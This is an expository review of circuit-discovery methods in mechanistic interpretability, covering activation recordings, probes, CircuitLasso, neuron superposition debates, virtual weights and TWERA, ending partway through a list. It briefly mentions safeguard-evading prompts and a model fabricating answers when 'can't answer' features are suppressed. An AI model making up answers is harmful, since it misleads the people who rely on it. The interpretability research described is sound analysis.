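# Mapping the internal circuits of neural networks from noisy and conflicting evidence

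## What a circuit is and what data bear on it

A circuit is the part of a trained neural network that carries out one particular behaviour. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers have to search for circuits because developers design a training procedure, not the circuits themselves, and the procedure produces a very large collection of unlabelled numbers.

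A standard example of a behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and studied it in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by present standards. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a person can write down a procedure that solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. They tested the model on 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This result doesn't show whether the network follows anything like that procedure, or which of its parts produce the answer.

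Most of the reasons for wanting a map of those parts are practical. When a model makes a strange mistake, a map would show an engineer where to look for the fault. A map would also help auditors, because behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the cases that call for looking inside the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) adds that someone who knows the mechanism should be able to predict how the network will behave on inputs nobody has tried. In a small example, Wang and colleagues used their understanding of the IOI mechanism to construct sentences meant to trip the model up. These uses are more hopes than accomplishments, and Barez and colleagues caution that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests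 does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

### The network as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token. The list starts as an encoding of the token and its position, then goes through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads and one MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small, ordinary neural network). Each of these units takes the list as input and adds the result of its computation back into the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next one.

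Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running list the residual stream, and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What matters for mapping is that the stream is a plain sum. After layer ℓ it equals

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the initial encoding, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. The heads within a layer work independently, so $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is itself a sum with one term per head. A later unit can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. There is one complication: the network rescales the stream before each unit takes its input. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues note, one can treat the rescaling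 as approximately a constant factor, and the additive picture survives.

An MLP block works on each token's list separately, whereas a head moves information from one token to another. In the example sentence, the model makes its prediction at "to", many tokens after "Mary", so at least one head has to carry something about Mary across the gap. A head has three inputs, called the query, keys and values. The query is computed at the token the head writes to, and the keys are computed at that token and the ones before it. How well the query matches each key sets how much the head takes from that key's token, and the values determine what it takes.

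Each unit's input is the sum of everything that earlier units added, so every earlier unit connects directly to every later one, even from the first layer to the last. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph whose arrows all run forward. A component is a unit that the researcher treats as one node of the graph, and an edge is a connection that carries one component's output into another's input. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) counts 158 nodes in GPT-2 small (144 heads, twelve MLP blocks, the token input and the final logits) and roughly 32,000 edges, with each head's query, key and value inputs counted separately. Most of these edges end at heads. A head in the twelfth layer can receive output from 144 earlier components (132 heads, eleven MLP blocks and the token input) through each of its three inputs, so it has 432 incoming edges.

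An activation is the value a component takes on a given input, whereas a weight is a number fixed by training that stays the same for every input. A circuit is a set of components and edges proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. Wang and colleagues, for example, proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. A circuit remains a proposal because no one can test every alternative. If each edge can be either in or out, GPT-2 small allows about 2 to the power of 32,000 candidate sets.

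### What researchers can measure

Researchers use three kinds of data to choose among these candidate circuits. Activation data record the values that components take when the network runs on chosen inputs. Weight data record how the network will transform any values it receives. Intervention data record how the output changes when a researcher overwrites an internal value and lets the rest of the computation continue. None of these data show a circuit directly, so researchers have to infer one from them.

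Nearly all of this work depends on comparing two inputs. The model shows the behaviour on the clean input. The corrupt input is very similar but differs in the detail the behaviour depends on. Any component whose activation is the same on both cannot be responsible for the difference in output. A researcher can also overwrite a clean activation with the corresponding corrupt one and see how much of the behaviour disappears. The two inputs should line up token for token, so that each activation on one has an obvious counterpart on the other; Wang and colleagues used only single-token names.

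Wang and colleagues corrupted the Mary sentence by keeping the template and putting in three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and the sentence no longer has a single sensible answer. Khadka instead swaps one name so that the answer changes. For example, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right completion. The choice affects which components the comparison can detect. Both sentences in Khadka's pair repeat a name, so a component that signals only that some name has occurred twice takes the same value on each, and the comparison misses it. Using three unrelated names removes the repetition, so the comparison detects the component. Wang and colleagues wanted to detect it, so they rejected a reference set of ordinary IOI sentences, all of which repeat a name.

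Researchers usually measure changes in the output on IOI with a single number, the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". It is positive when the model favours the right name. It should average near zero on corrupt sentences with three unrelated names, since neither Mary nor John appears in them. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the clean sentences. A difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so in a sentence with a difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

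The subtraction removes whatever raises both names equally, which is both an advantage and a limitation. Wang and colleagues found that the model gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, and much of the remainder must go to words that are neither name, such as "the" in "gave a drink to the cashier". A component that helps the model expect a name, whichever name it is, does not change the logit difference. A circuit found using the logit difference therefore explains the choice between Mary and John, but may not explain why the model predicts a person at all. Success rates also depend on the measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI is about 80%, compared with 99.3%. The most likely reason is a stricter standard, such as one that requires "Mary" to beat every other token and not just "John".

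### Choices that come before the data

Researchers make several choices before they measure anything. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the routine that earlier circuit studies followed. Researchers pick a behaviour, assemble inputs that bring it out, fix an output measure and decide how finely to divide the network. They then test which components and edges they can do without. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "circuit" as an operational term whose meaning depends on the method, and warns against speaking of "the" circuit for a task. The choices in the routine support the view that a circuit is always defined relative to a behaviour, a set of inputs, a measure and a level of detail.

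The behaviour is a human category, and a network may not have a separate mechanism for it. What a linguist would call identifying the indirect object, for example, might be handled by a broader mechanism for names. Sharkey and colleagues also worry that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes mapping an arbitrary behaviour look easier than it is. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes writing well-formed pairs of clean and corrupt inputs as the practical bottleneck that has kept the field largely to a few canonical tasks.

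The main decision about inputs is whether to explain the network's behavior on many or on one. Barez and colleagues describe one line of work that looks for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a whole dataset, and another that traces how the network produced its output for a single query. A circuit that accounts for the average over thousands of IOI sentences may include components that do nothing for the sentence about Mary and John, and may omit a component that this sentence needs.

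The output measure has to suit the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien of how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Any two-digit number above 17 is a good ending, so the study measures the total probability of the good endings minus that of the bad ones, rather than the difference between two logits. Several measures may make sense for the same behaviour and still give different results. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, starts from the full graph and removes edges whose removal barely changes the output. On IOI, it recovered the previously published circuit less well when they measured the output by logit difference than when they used the KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities across the entire vocabulary. On a different task, completing the documentation for a Python function, the task's own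 measure worked well.

That leaves the size of the components. A node can be a whole attention head or MLP block, or a single neuron inside a block, or a feature, meaning a direction in the space of activations that researchers read as standing for one thing (they disagree about which of these units is the natural one). As *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes, some studies also give one component several nodes, one for each token position, where it seems to play different roles at different places in the sentence. Two studies of the same task in the same network can therefore start from quite different graphs:

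| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Khadka |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | One for each attention head at each token position | One for each attention head and MLP block, plus the input and the logits |
| MLP blocks | Always left running, never part of the circuit | Part of the graph, so the search can keep or drop their edges |
| Corrupt input | Three unrelated names in the same template | A swap of one name, which changes the answer |
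| Main output measure | Logit difference | KL divergence from the full model's predictions |

In early tests, Wang and colleagues could knock out any single MLP block except the first and the model still did the task well, but it failed when they knocked out every block after the first. The later blocks evidently contribute something collectively. The published circuit leaves out that contribution because Wang and colleagues had decided to study attention heads, and they did not claim that the 26 heads were the complete mechanism.

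The same decision changes what counts as a connection. When Wang and colleagues measured the direct effect of one head on another, they included routes that pass through MLP blocks, so an influence that takes such a route is a single edge in their graph. In Khadka's graph the MLP block is a node, so the same influence takes two edges, one into the block and one out of it. Counting the edges that two such circuits share would therefore show a disagreement even if the network had done exactly the same thing in both studies.

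## Evidence from activations

Activations are easy to collect because one ordinary run of the network gives the value of every component at every token. But inferring a circuit from them is hard, because the values alone don't show which components affected which others.

### What a recording can show

The simplest use of recorded activations is to find out which inputs activate a component. A researcher runs many sentences through the model, picks out those on which the component is most active, and looks for what they have in common. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this for features in GPT-2 small in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. One feature in the last layer was active on "Kiss himself" and "This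 window just opens itself", and only at the word ending in "-self". To check this, they replaced "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry" with "him" or "he", and the feature's value at that word fell from 1.35 to 0.

Descriptions of this kind cover what activates a component but can miss what it does next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Someone with only the list of activating inputs would see two unrelated subjects.

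Researchers can also use probes to test what information the activations contain. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. If it does well on inputs it was not trained on, the activations contain information about that property in a form that a simple function can extract, though the network may not use it.

Probes have so many inputs that they can succeed for the wrong reasons. Yin and colleagues trained a probe to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 32,768 feature values from GPT-2 small's last layer and 8,551 sentences. It classified 99.4% of the training sentences correctly, but only 71.1% of new ones. A mild penalty on large coefficients raised accuracy on new sentences to 72.8%. A penalty strong enough to push nearly every coefficient to zero still left accuracy at 69.1%, most likely because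 the probe labeled every test sentence grammatical and about that share of them are. If so, the features improved accuracy by less than four percentage points.

A probe can also learn a different property from the one the researcher intended. Yin and colleagues report a classifier that predicted people's professions from the internal values of Google's Gemma-2-2B. In its training biographies, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a balanced test set, it scored 69.6% overall but only 4.1% on the group it handled worst, so it must have relied heavily on gender.

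Recordings also show which components are active together. If the activations of two components rise and fall together over thousands of inputs, the components may belong to the same mechanism, and one may feed the other. Since every edge in the graph runs forward, an edge between them would have to run from the earlier component to the later one.

### Inferring edges by regression

CircuitLasso, the method that Yin and colleagues propose, turns this idea into a procedure for finding edges. It takes its name from the lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. In the version for ordinary components, the procedure is:

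1. Run the model on a set of clean and corrupt inputs, and pool the two sets instead of comparing them pair by pair.
2. Record the outputs of attention and MLP blocks at L locations, each a list of d numbers, and average each list over the tokens of the input.
3. Put the locations in the order in which the network computes them, with attention before MLP within a layer.
4. Predict the values at each location from the values at all earlier locations, using the lasso.
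5. Draw an edge wherever a coefficient is not zero.

If H is the table of recorded values, with one row per number and one column per input, the method looks for the matrix of coefficients A that minimises

$$\lVert H - A^{\top} H \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the total squared error of the predictions, the second is the penalty, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The method fixes at zero every coefficient that would run from a later location to an earlier one.

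The procedure treats each component as a weighted sum of earlier ones, which is wrong for a transformer, and assumes that the recorded components include everything that matters, which is at best roughly true. Yin and colleagues accept both points. They present the regression as a stand-in for the network's real computation, suited to finding which components depend on which, and warn against treating the coefficients as causal effects. Averaging over the tokens in a sentence also erases the movement of information between them, which the IOI mechanism requires.

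The attraction is speed. Yin and colleagues compare CircuitLasso with EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if an edge carried its value from the corrupt input. Both methods need one run of the model per input to collect activations. EAP-IG then needs, by their count, another forward run and a backward one, while CircuitLasso needs only the regression. For M inputs of n tokens, the extra costs are roughly

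$$\text{CircuitLasso: } \frac{M L (L-1) d^2}{2\sqrt{\epsilon}} \qquad \text{EAP-IG: } 12 M S n d^2 (2+f) + 12 M S n^2 d$$

where S is the number of layers, f is how many times wider an MLP block is inside than outside, and ε is the error at which the regression stops. The cost of the regression grows with the square of the number of locations, but doesn't depend on the length of the input. For GPT-2 small, with 24 attention and MLP outputs and ε set at 0.0001, the formulas favour CircuitLasso once inputs exceed about 32 tokens, which is longer than a typical IOI sentence. They leave out constant factors, though, and the measured times were better. On one graphics processor CircuitLasso averaged 16.3 seconds per task and EAP-IG 49.1.

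Those times come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose true circuits are known. Yin and colleagues tested each method on 16 of its synthetic cases and an IOI case, and scored it by structural Hamming distance, the number of edges wrongly added or missed. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16, EAP-IG 2.98, and EAP, the simpler method that EAP-IG refines, 3.61. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso did best, at 2.84, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. Based on these results, Yin and colleagues claim that CircuitLasso matches the accuracy of EAP-IG in a third of the time.

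However, the scores look better than they are because the test circuits are tiny. The 16 synthetic circuits have between two and eight edges, with an average of 3.3, so a method that proposed no edges would average 3.3 errors. CircuitLasso averages about 2.3 and EAP-IG about 2.2. (The published averages are higher because they include the IOI case, which adds about 16 errors for either method.) On average, CircuitLasso finds 40% of a circuit's true edges and EAP-IG finds 49%. Nine of the circuits have only two edges. EAP-IG finds one edge in each of these, while CircuitLasso finds one edge in seven of them and none in the other two. The two methods are comparable on these tests, as claimed, but mostly because both miss more than half of a circuit's true edges on average.

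### Correlation without influence

Two components' activations can correlate because a third component drives both. Suppose an early head signals that a name has occurred twice, and two later heads each respond to the signal. The later heads' activations will correlate across sentences even if neither receives input from the other. If the early head is among the recorded components, a regression can attribute the shared variation to it and leave out the false edge between the later heads. Otherwise, the regression can't distinguish the shared input from a direct connection.

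The common cause can also be in the text. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso found an edge from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to the layer-12 feature for "-self". Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and attribute it to sentences that contain both ideas. "He said that himself was hungry" shows how this can happen. Attention heads cannot read from later tokens, so nothing the model computes at "hungry" can affect what it computes at "himself". But averaging the values over the whole sentence discards the word order, and both features then appear active together.

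Fields such as epidemiology and economics have statistical methods, known as causal discovery, for this problem. Many rely on tests of conditional independence. Suppose A influences B and B influences C, with some random disturbance at each step. A and C will correlate, but among cases with the same value of B, knowing A doesn't help predict C. These methods therefore delete the edge between A and C and keep the other two.

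Networks usually lack the random disturbance. As Yin and colleagues point out, running a model twice on one prompt gives identical activations. For example, three units might be computed in the order A, B, C, with B always twice A. One network could compute C by tripling B, while another could compute it by multiplying A by six, without using B. C is six times A in both networks, so these activations alone can't show which circuit produced them.

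| Input | A | B | C, if it is 3 × B | C, if it is 6 × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

The two networks give the same recordings, however many inputs are used. One test checks whether B and C are related when A is held fixed. When A is 2, for example, B is always 4 and C is always 12. Because neither varies, the test finds them independent and deletes the edge between them. It also deletes the edge between A and C when B is fixed, and between A and B when C is fixed. A procedure that runs all three tests therefore ends up with no edges, even though the three units are perfectly correlated and one certainly drives another. With random disturbances, B would still vary a little when A was fixed, and C would vary with it in the first network but not in the second.

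Regression doesn't solve this problem. It can predict C perfectly as six times A, three times B, or twice A plus twice B. A plain lasso would choose three times B for both networks, because that option has the smallest sum of coefficients. CircuitLasso first rescales every predictor to the same size, which makes A and B identical and leaves no basis for choosing between them. Knowing the order of computation doesn't help either, because it is the same in both networks. Overwriting B would distinguish the networks, but that is an intervention.

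Units in a real network are seldom exact multiples of one another. Each depends nonlinearly on many earlier units, so a linear fit leaves a remainder. Yin and colleagues treat this remainder as approximation error rather than random noise, so they do not rely on the theorems under which causal discovery recovers the true graph. They argue that a real dependency will generally produce a nonzero coefficient. This is plausible, but a nonzero coefficient does not always indicate a real dependency, as the hunger edge and the three units both show. The risk of false edges is greater with learned features. The study used 32,768 features per layer of GPT-2 small and 8,551 sentences, so even without exact multiples, many different sets of edges could have fitted the recordings equally well, and the choice among them would depend heavily on the penalty.

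### Superposition and the choice of unit

All of this assumes that each unit has an identifiable meaning. A researcher can easily recognise an edge from a hunger feature to a "-self" feature as suspicious because both features have clear labels. If a unit responds to several unrelated things, the researcher can't tell what information an edge into it carries.

Single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two terms, because superposition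 is a hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemanticity.

Two neurons are enough to show how superposition could work. They can represent three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart. Reading one feature back gives 1 when only that feature is active and −0.5 when only one of the others is, and a nonlinearity that turns negative values into zero removes this error. When two features are active together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only if the features seldom occur together. Each neuron also helps represent at least two of the features.

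If networks work this way, the neuron is the wrong unit and researchers have to recover the features first. They usually use sparse autoencoders, which turn the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream into 32,768 features, few of them active at once, and then reconstruct the original numbers from those features. The reconstruction is never exact, so a circuit made of such features leaves part of the network's computation unexplained. The features can also be polysemantic. Transcoders, a close relative of sparse autoencoders, approximate what an MLP block computes.

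Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether the extra network is necessary. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and "The parent" to "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb. They then kept the highest-ranked units, set the rest to their average values, and measured on 40 new pairs how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved nearly all of that preference. Circuits of about 200 learned features did no better.

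Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features over neurons, and Arora and colleagues trace this to where those comparisons measured activations and how they ranked neurons. An MLP block expands its input into a longer list of hidden values, applies a nonlinearity to each separately, and then mixes them into the output it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies had used the mixed output. Using the hidden values, which are the neurons proper, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Ranking the neurons with a newer gradient method closed most of the remaining gap.

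These results depend on gradients and ablations as well as recordings, so they go beyond activation evidence. They show that a neuron-level map can have few nodes, but it is less clear whether a person could read it. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for anyone to interpret easily, and when they also mapped connections, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. They were more successful at interpreting how the model answers which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

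### Are neurons readable after all?

On 15 October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have. It also fires at the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he clarified in a 30 October revision that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share.

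Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones. One language neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. He attributes much of the other apparent polysemanticity to poor tools and outdated architecture. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but he puts the share at 99–100% for a model with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data.

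He gives figures for two language models. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay's estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole seems to be one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. If so, a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each, so the 90% figure overstates the share of whole neurons that have a single meaning.

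Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen3-32B audit preliminary, and they are best read that way. The judgement behind each count is a bigger concern than sample size, since 500 neurons are enough to estimate a share of 70% to within about four points. The 2023 project scored machine-written descriptions by how well they predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the new figures count neurons that seem to have one main meaning, so Mowshowitz is right that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. People are also good at finding a pattern in almost any collection of examples. Sometimes the pattern is real. Cammarata describes a neuron that fired on "pr" and on apparently random strings in web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words once decoded. But without a rule for when to stop looking for a pattern, no neuron will ever count as polysemantic.

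Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects on largely these grounds. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The Hindustan Times reports a separate worry that explaining some of a neuron's behavior doesn't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different, and dangerous, when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This objection would hold even if every label in the audit were right, because a label describes a neuron on its own and a circuit depends on combinations of neurons.

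Goodfire itself published the technical paper that the essay promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The paper describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Its methods are better suited to the dispute than the essay's counts. They include simulation, in which a written description must predict how a neuron fires, and a comparison with random directions in activation space. If random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, a high share of readable neurons would be weak evidence about the network. The paper also sorts each neuron's activity into modes according to the surrounding circuit, so a "Colorado" neuron, for example, can have a rare "Tornado" mode.

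In a post that followed on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap examine a narrower question, how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at the same moment. They estimate that this happens in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could still mean different things on different inputs. But it may be enough for mapping how a model processes a single input. Their work also suggests that such a map will contain many neurons, because they usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong, even though most of the neurons involved represented something related to that fact.

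## Evidence from weights

Weights can answer some questions that recordings cannot. In the earlier example of units A, B and C, no set of activations could show whether C was computed as three times B or six times A. The weights would show which, because the connection from B to C would be 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. A transformer is harder to read in this way because its components connect only through the residual stream, with nonlinear steps in between.

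### What a head's weights determine

Attention heads are the easier case. A head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get its queries, keys and values. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts the result into what the head adds back to the stream. Let $x_i$ be the stream at the token the head writes to and $x_j$ the stream at that token or an earlier one. Leaving out rescaling and constant offsets, the match between query and key is

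$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_i^\top \, (W_Q^\top W_K) \, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of a query, 64 in GPT-2 small. The head turns its scores into shares that sum to one. For each token $j$, it then adds $W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream at token $i$, multiplied by that token's share.

The four matrices therefore act only as two products. The QK matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which tokens the head takes information from, and the OV matrix, $W_O W_V$, determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues made this split in 2021, and much of the later work on weights starts from it. The separate matrices have no fixed meaning. For example, doubling every number in $W_Q$ and halving every number in $W_K$ does not change the head's behavior.

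Products of a model's weight matrices hold for every input, whereas a recorded attention pattern describes only one. Multiplying a head's OV matrix by the vectors for input and output tokens gives a table of how much copying from each input token raises the logit of each output token. In a head that copies names, "Mary" would raise "Mary" and "John" would raise "John". Multiplying one head's OV matrix by a later head's QK matrix shows how the first head's output would alter the second head's scores. But the products don't show what input a head will receive, which in a deep network includes everything that earlier layers have added.

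No such product exists for an MLP block, because a nonlinearity sits between its two weight matrices.

### Transcoders and virtual weights

Researchers get around the nonlinearity with a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations it takes in, a transcoder takes in an MLP block's input and tries to predict the block's output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as

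$$z = f(W_{enc} h + b_{enc}) \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec} z + b_{dec}$$

where $h$ is the block's input, $z$ is a long list of feature activations, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output and $f$ is a nonlinearity applied to each feature separately. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features, so on any one input most of $z$ is zero.

Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d$, which is what it adds to the stream. Take a feature $s$ in an early layer and a feature $t$ in a later one, at the same token. If $s$ has activation $a_s$, it adds $a_s d_s$ to the stream. The stream is a sum, so that term is still there when the later layer takes its input. Feature $t$ multiplies the whole stream by its encoder vector:

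$$e_t \cdot h = a_s \, (d_s \cdot e_t) + \text{terms from everything else}$$

The number in brackets, $V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$, is the virtual weight from $s$ to $t$. No single parameter of the network contains it, but a researcher can calculate it for any pair of features without running the model. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) builds on this separation between the input-dependent activation and the fixed connection.

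Virtual weights cover only the direct route between two features at one token. Influence can reach $t$ through other features or through attention heads. Influence through a head also depends on the head's attention pattern, which varies with the input.

### Interference

A large virtual weight can be meaningless. Some connections, called interference, exist only because features share a limited space. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a transcoder has thousands of features per layer, so their vectors have to overlap. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04, and among a million random pairs the largest would be near 0.18.

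Ranking connections by virtual weight can put one that has no effect above one that does. Suppose a feature for chess openings has a virtual weight of 0.9 to a feature for French legal terms, but the two are never active at the same token. Whenever the legal feature is active, the chess feature contributes nothing to it. Two other features have a virtual weight of only 0.2 but are always active together, so their connection has an effect every time.

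*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sampled 1,000 features from an 18-layer research model at Anthropic and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest 0.0001% of positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together on those tokens. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clearer example from a one-layer model. The token "IN" has its largest direct weight to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. This weight connects two tokens rather than features learned by a transcoder, so a badly trained transcoder can't be the cause.

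Ameisen and colleagues correct for interference with statistics on which features are active together. Their target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} \, V_{ij}$$

where $i$ is the source, $j$ is the target and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large sample of tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting each token in proportion to how active the target is there. If every active feature has the value 1, the two pairs above come out in the right order, but a third kind of pair does not:

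| Virtual weight | Active together | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never | 0 |
| 0.2 | Always | 0.2 |
| −0.9 | Never, because the source suppresses the target | 0 |

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ matters for rare features. A simpler version, ERA, multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation over all tokens, counting that activation as zero wherever the target is inactive. If the second pair were active on only 1% of tokens, its ERA would be 0.002, while its TWERA would still be 0.2.

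TWERA has a weakness, given in the table's last row. The more completely one feature suppresses another, the less the connection shows up in TWERA. For example, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, features for familiar people and topics suppress "can't answer" features, and Ameisen and colleagues needed this connection to explain why the model sometimes makes up an answer.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA values often differ greatly from the virtual weights and so depend on the dataset. Ameisen and colleagues partly concede this, since many connections with tiny virtual weights have high TWERA values. Weights were appealing largely because they hold for every input, and TWERA loses much of that advantage. Two features that are never active together in ordinary text might both be active in a strange prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, and the weight of 0.9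 would then matter. A TWERA map also has the weaknesses of correlation, so it can't serve as an independent check on a map inferred from activations.

Still, the correction does select components that matter more. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, applied a similar one to image-recognition transformers, multiplying each virtual weight by how often its two features were active together. For each of 50 image classes, they replaced the ten features with the strongest connections by their average values and measured accuracy:

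| Model | Intact | Reweighted | Virtual weights only | Co-activation only | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Removing the features chosen by the combined score lowered accuracy the most in all three models, so each part of the score adds something. Removing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by six points, which suggests that small differences in the table mean little. The test also removes features rather than connections, so it shows that the ranking finds important features, but the connections between them could still be wrong.

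The map is still large after interference is removed. Turner and colleagues' model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights. They estimated how much each virtual weight changed the model's predictions and removed those with the least effect first. Removing 70% raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only about 0.01 from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. But in a random sample of all the weights, nearly half reduced the loss on average, if only slightly. That leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret in a model with a single layer. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better way of dividing up the model would help more than a better way of filtering its weights.

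### Building an attribution graph

A researcher can avoid much of the interference by explaining one prompt at a time, because only features active on that prompt can contribute. An attribution graph is a map of those contributions. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features. Their largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.
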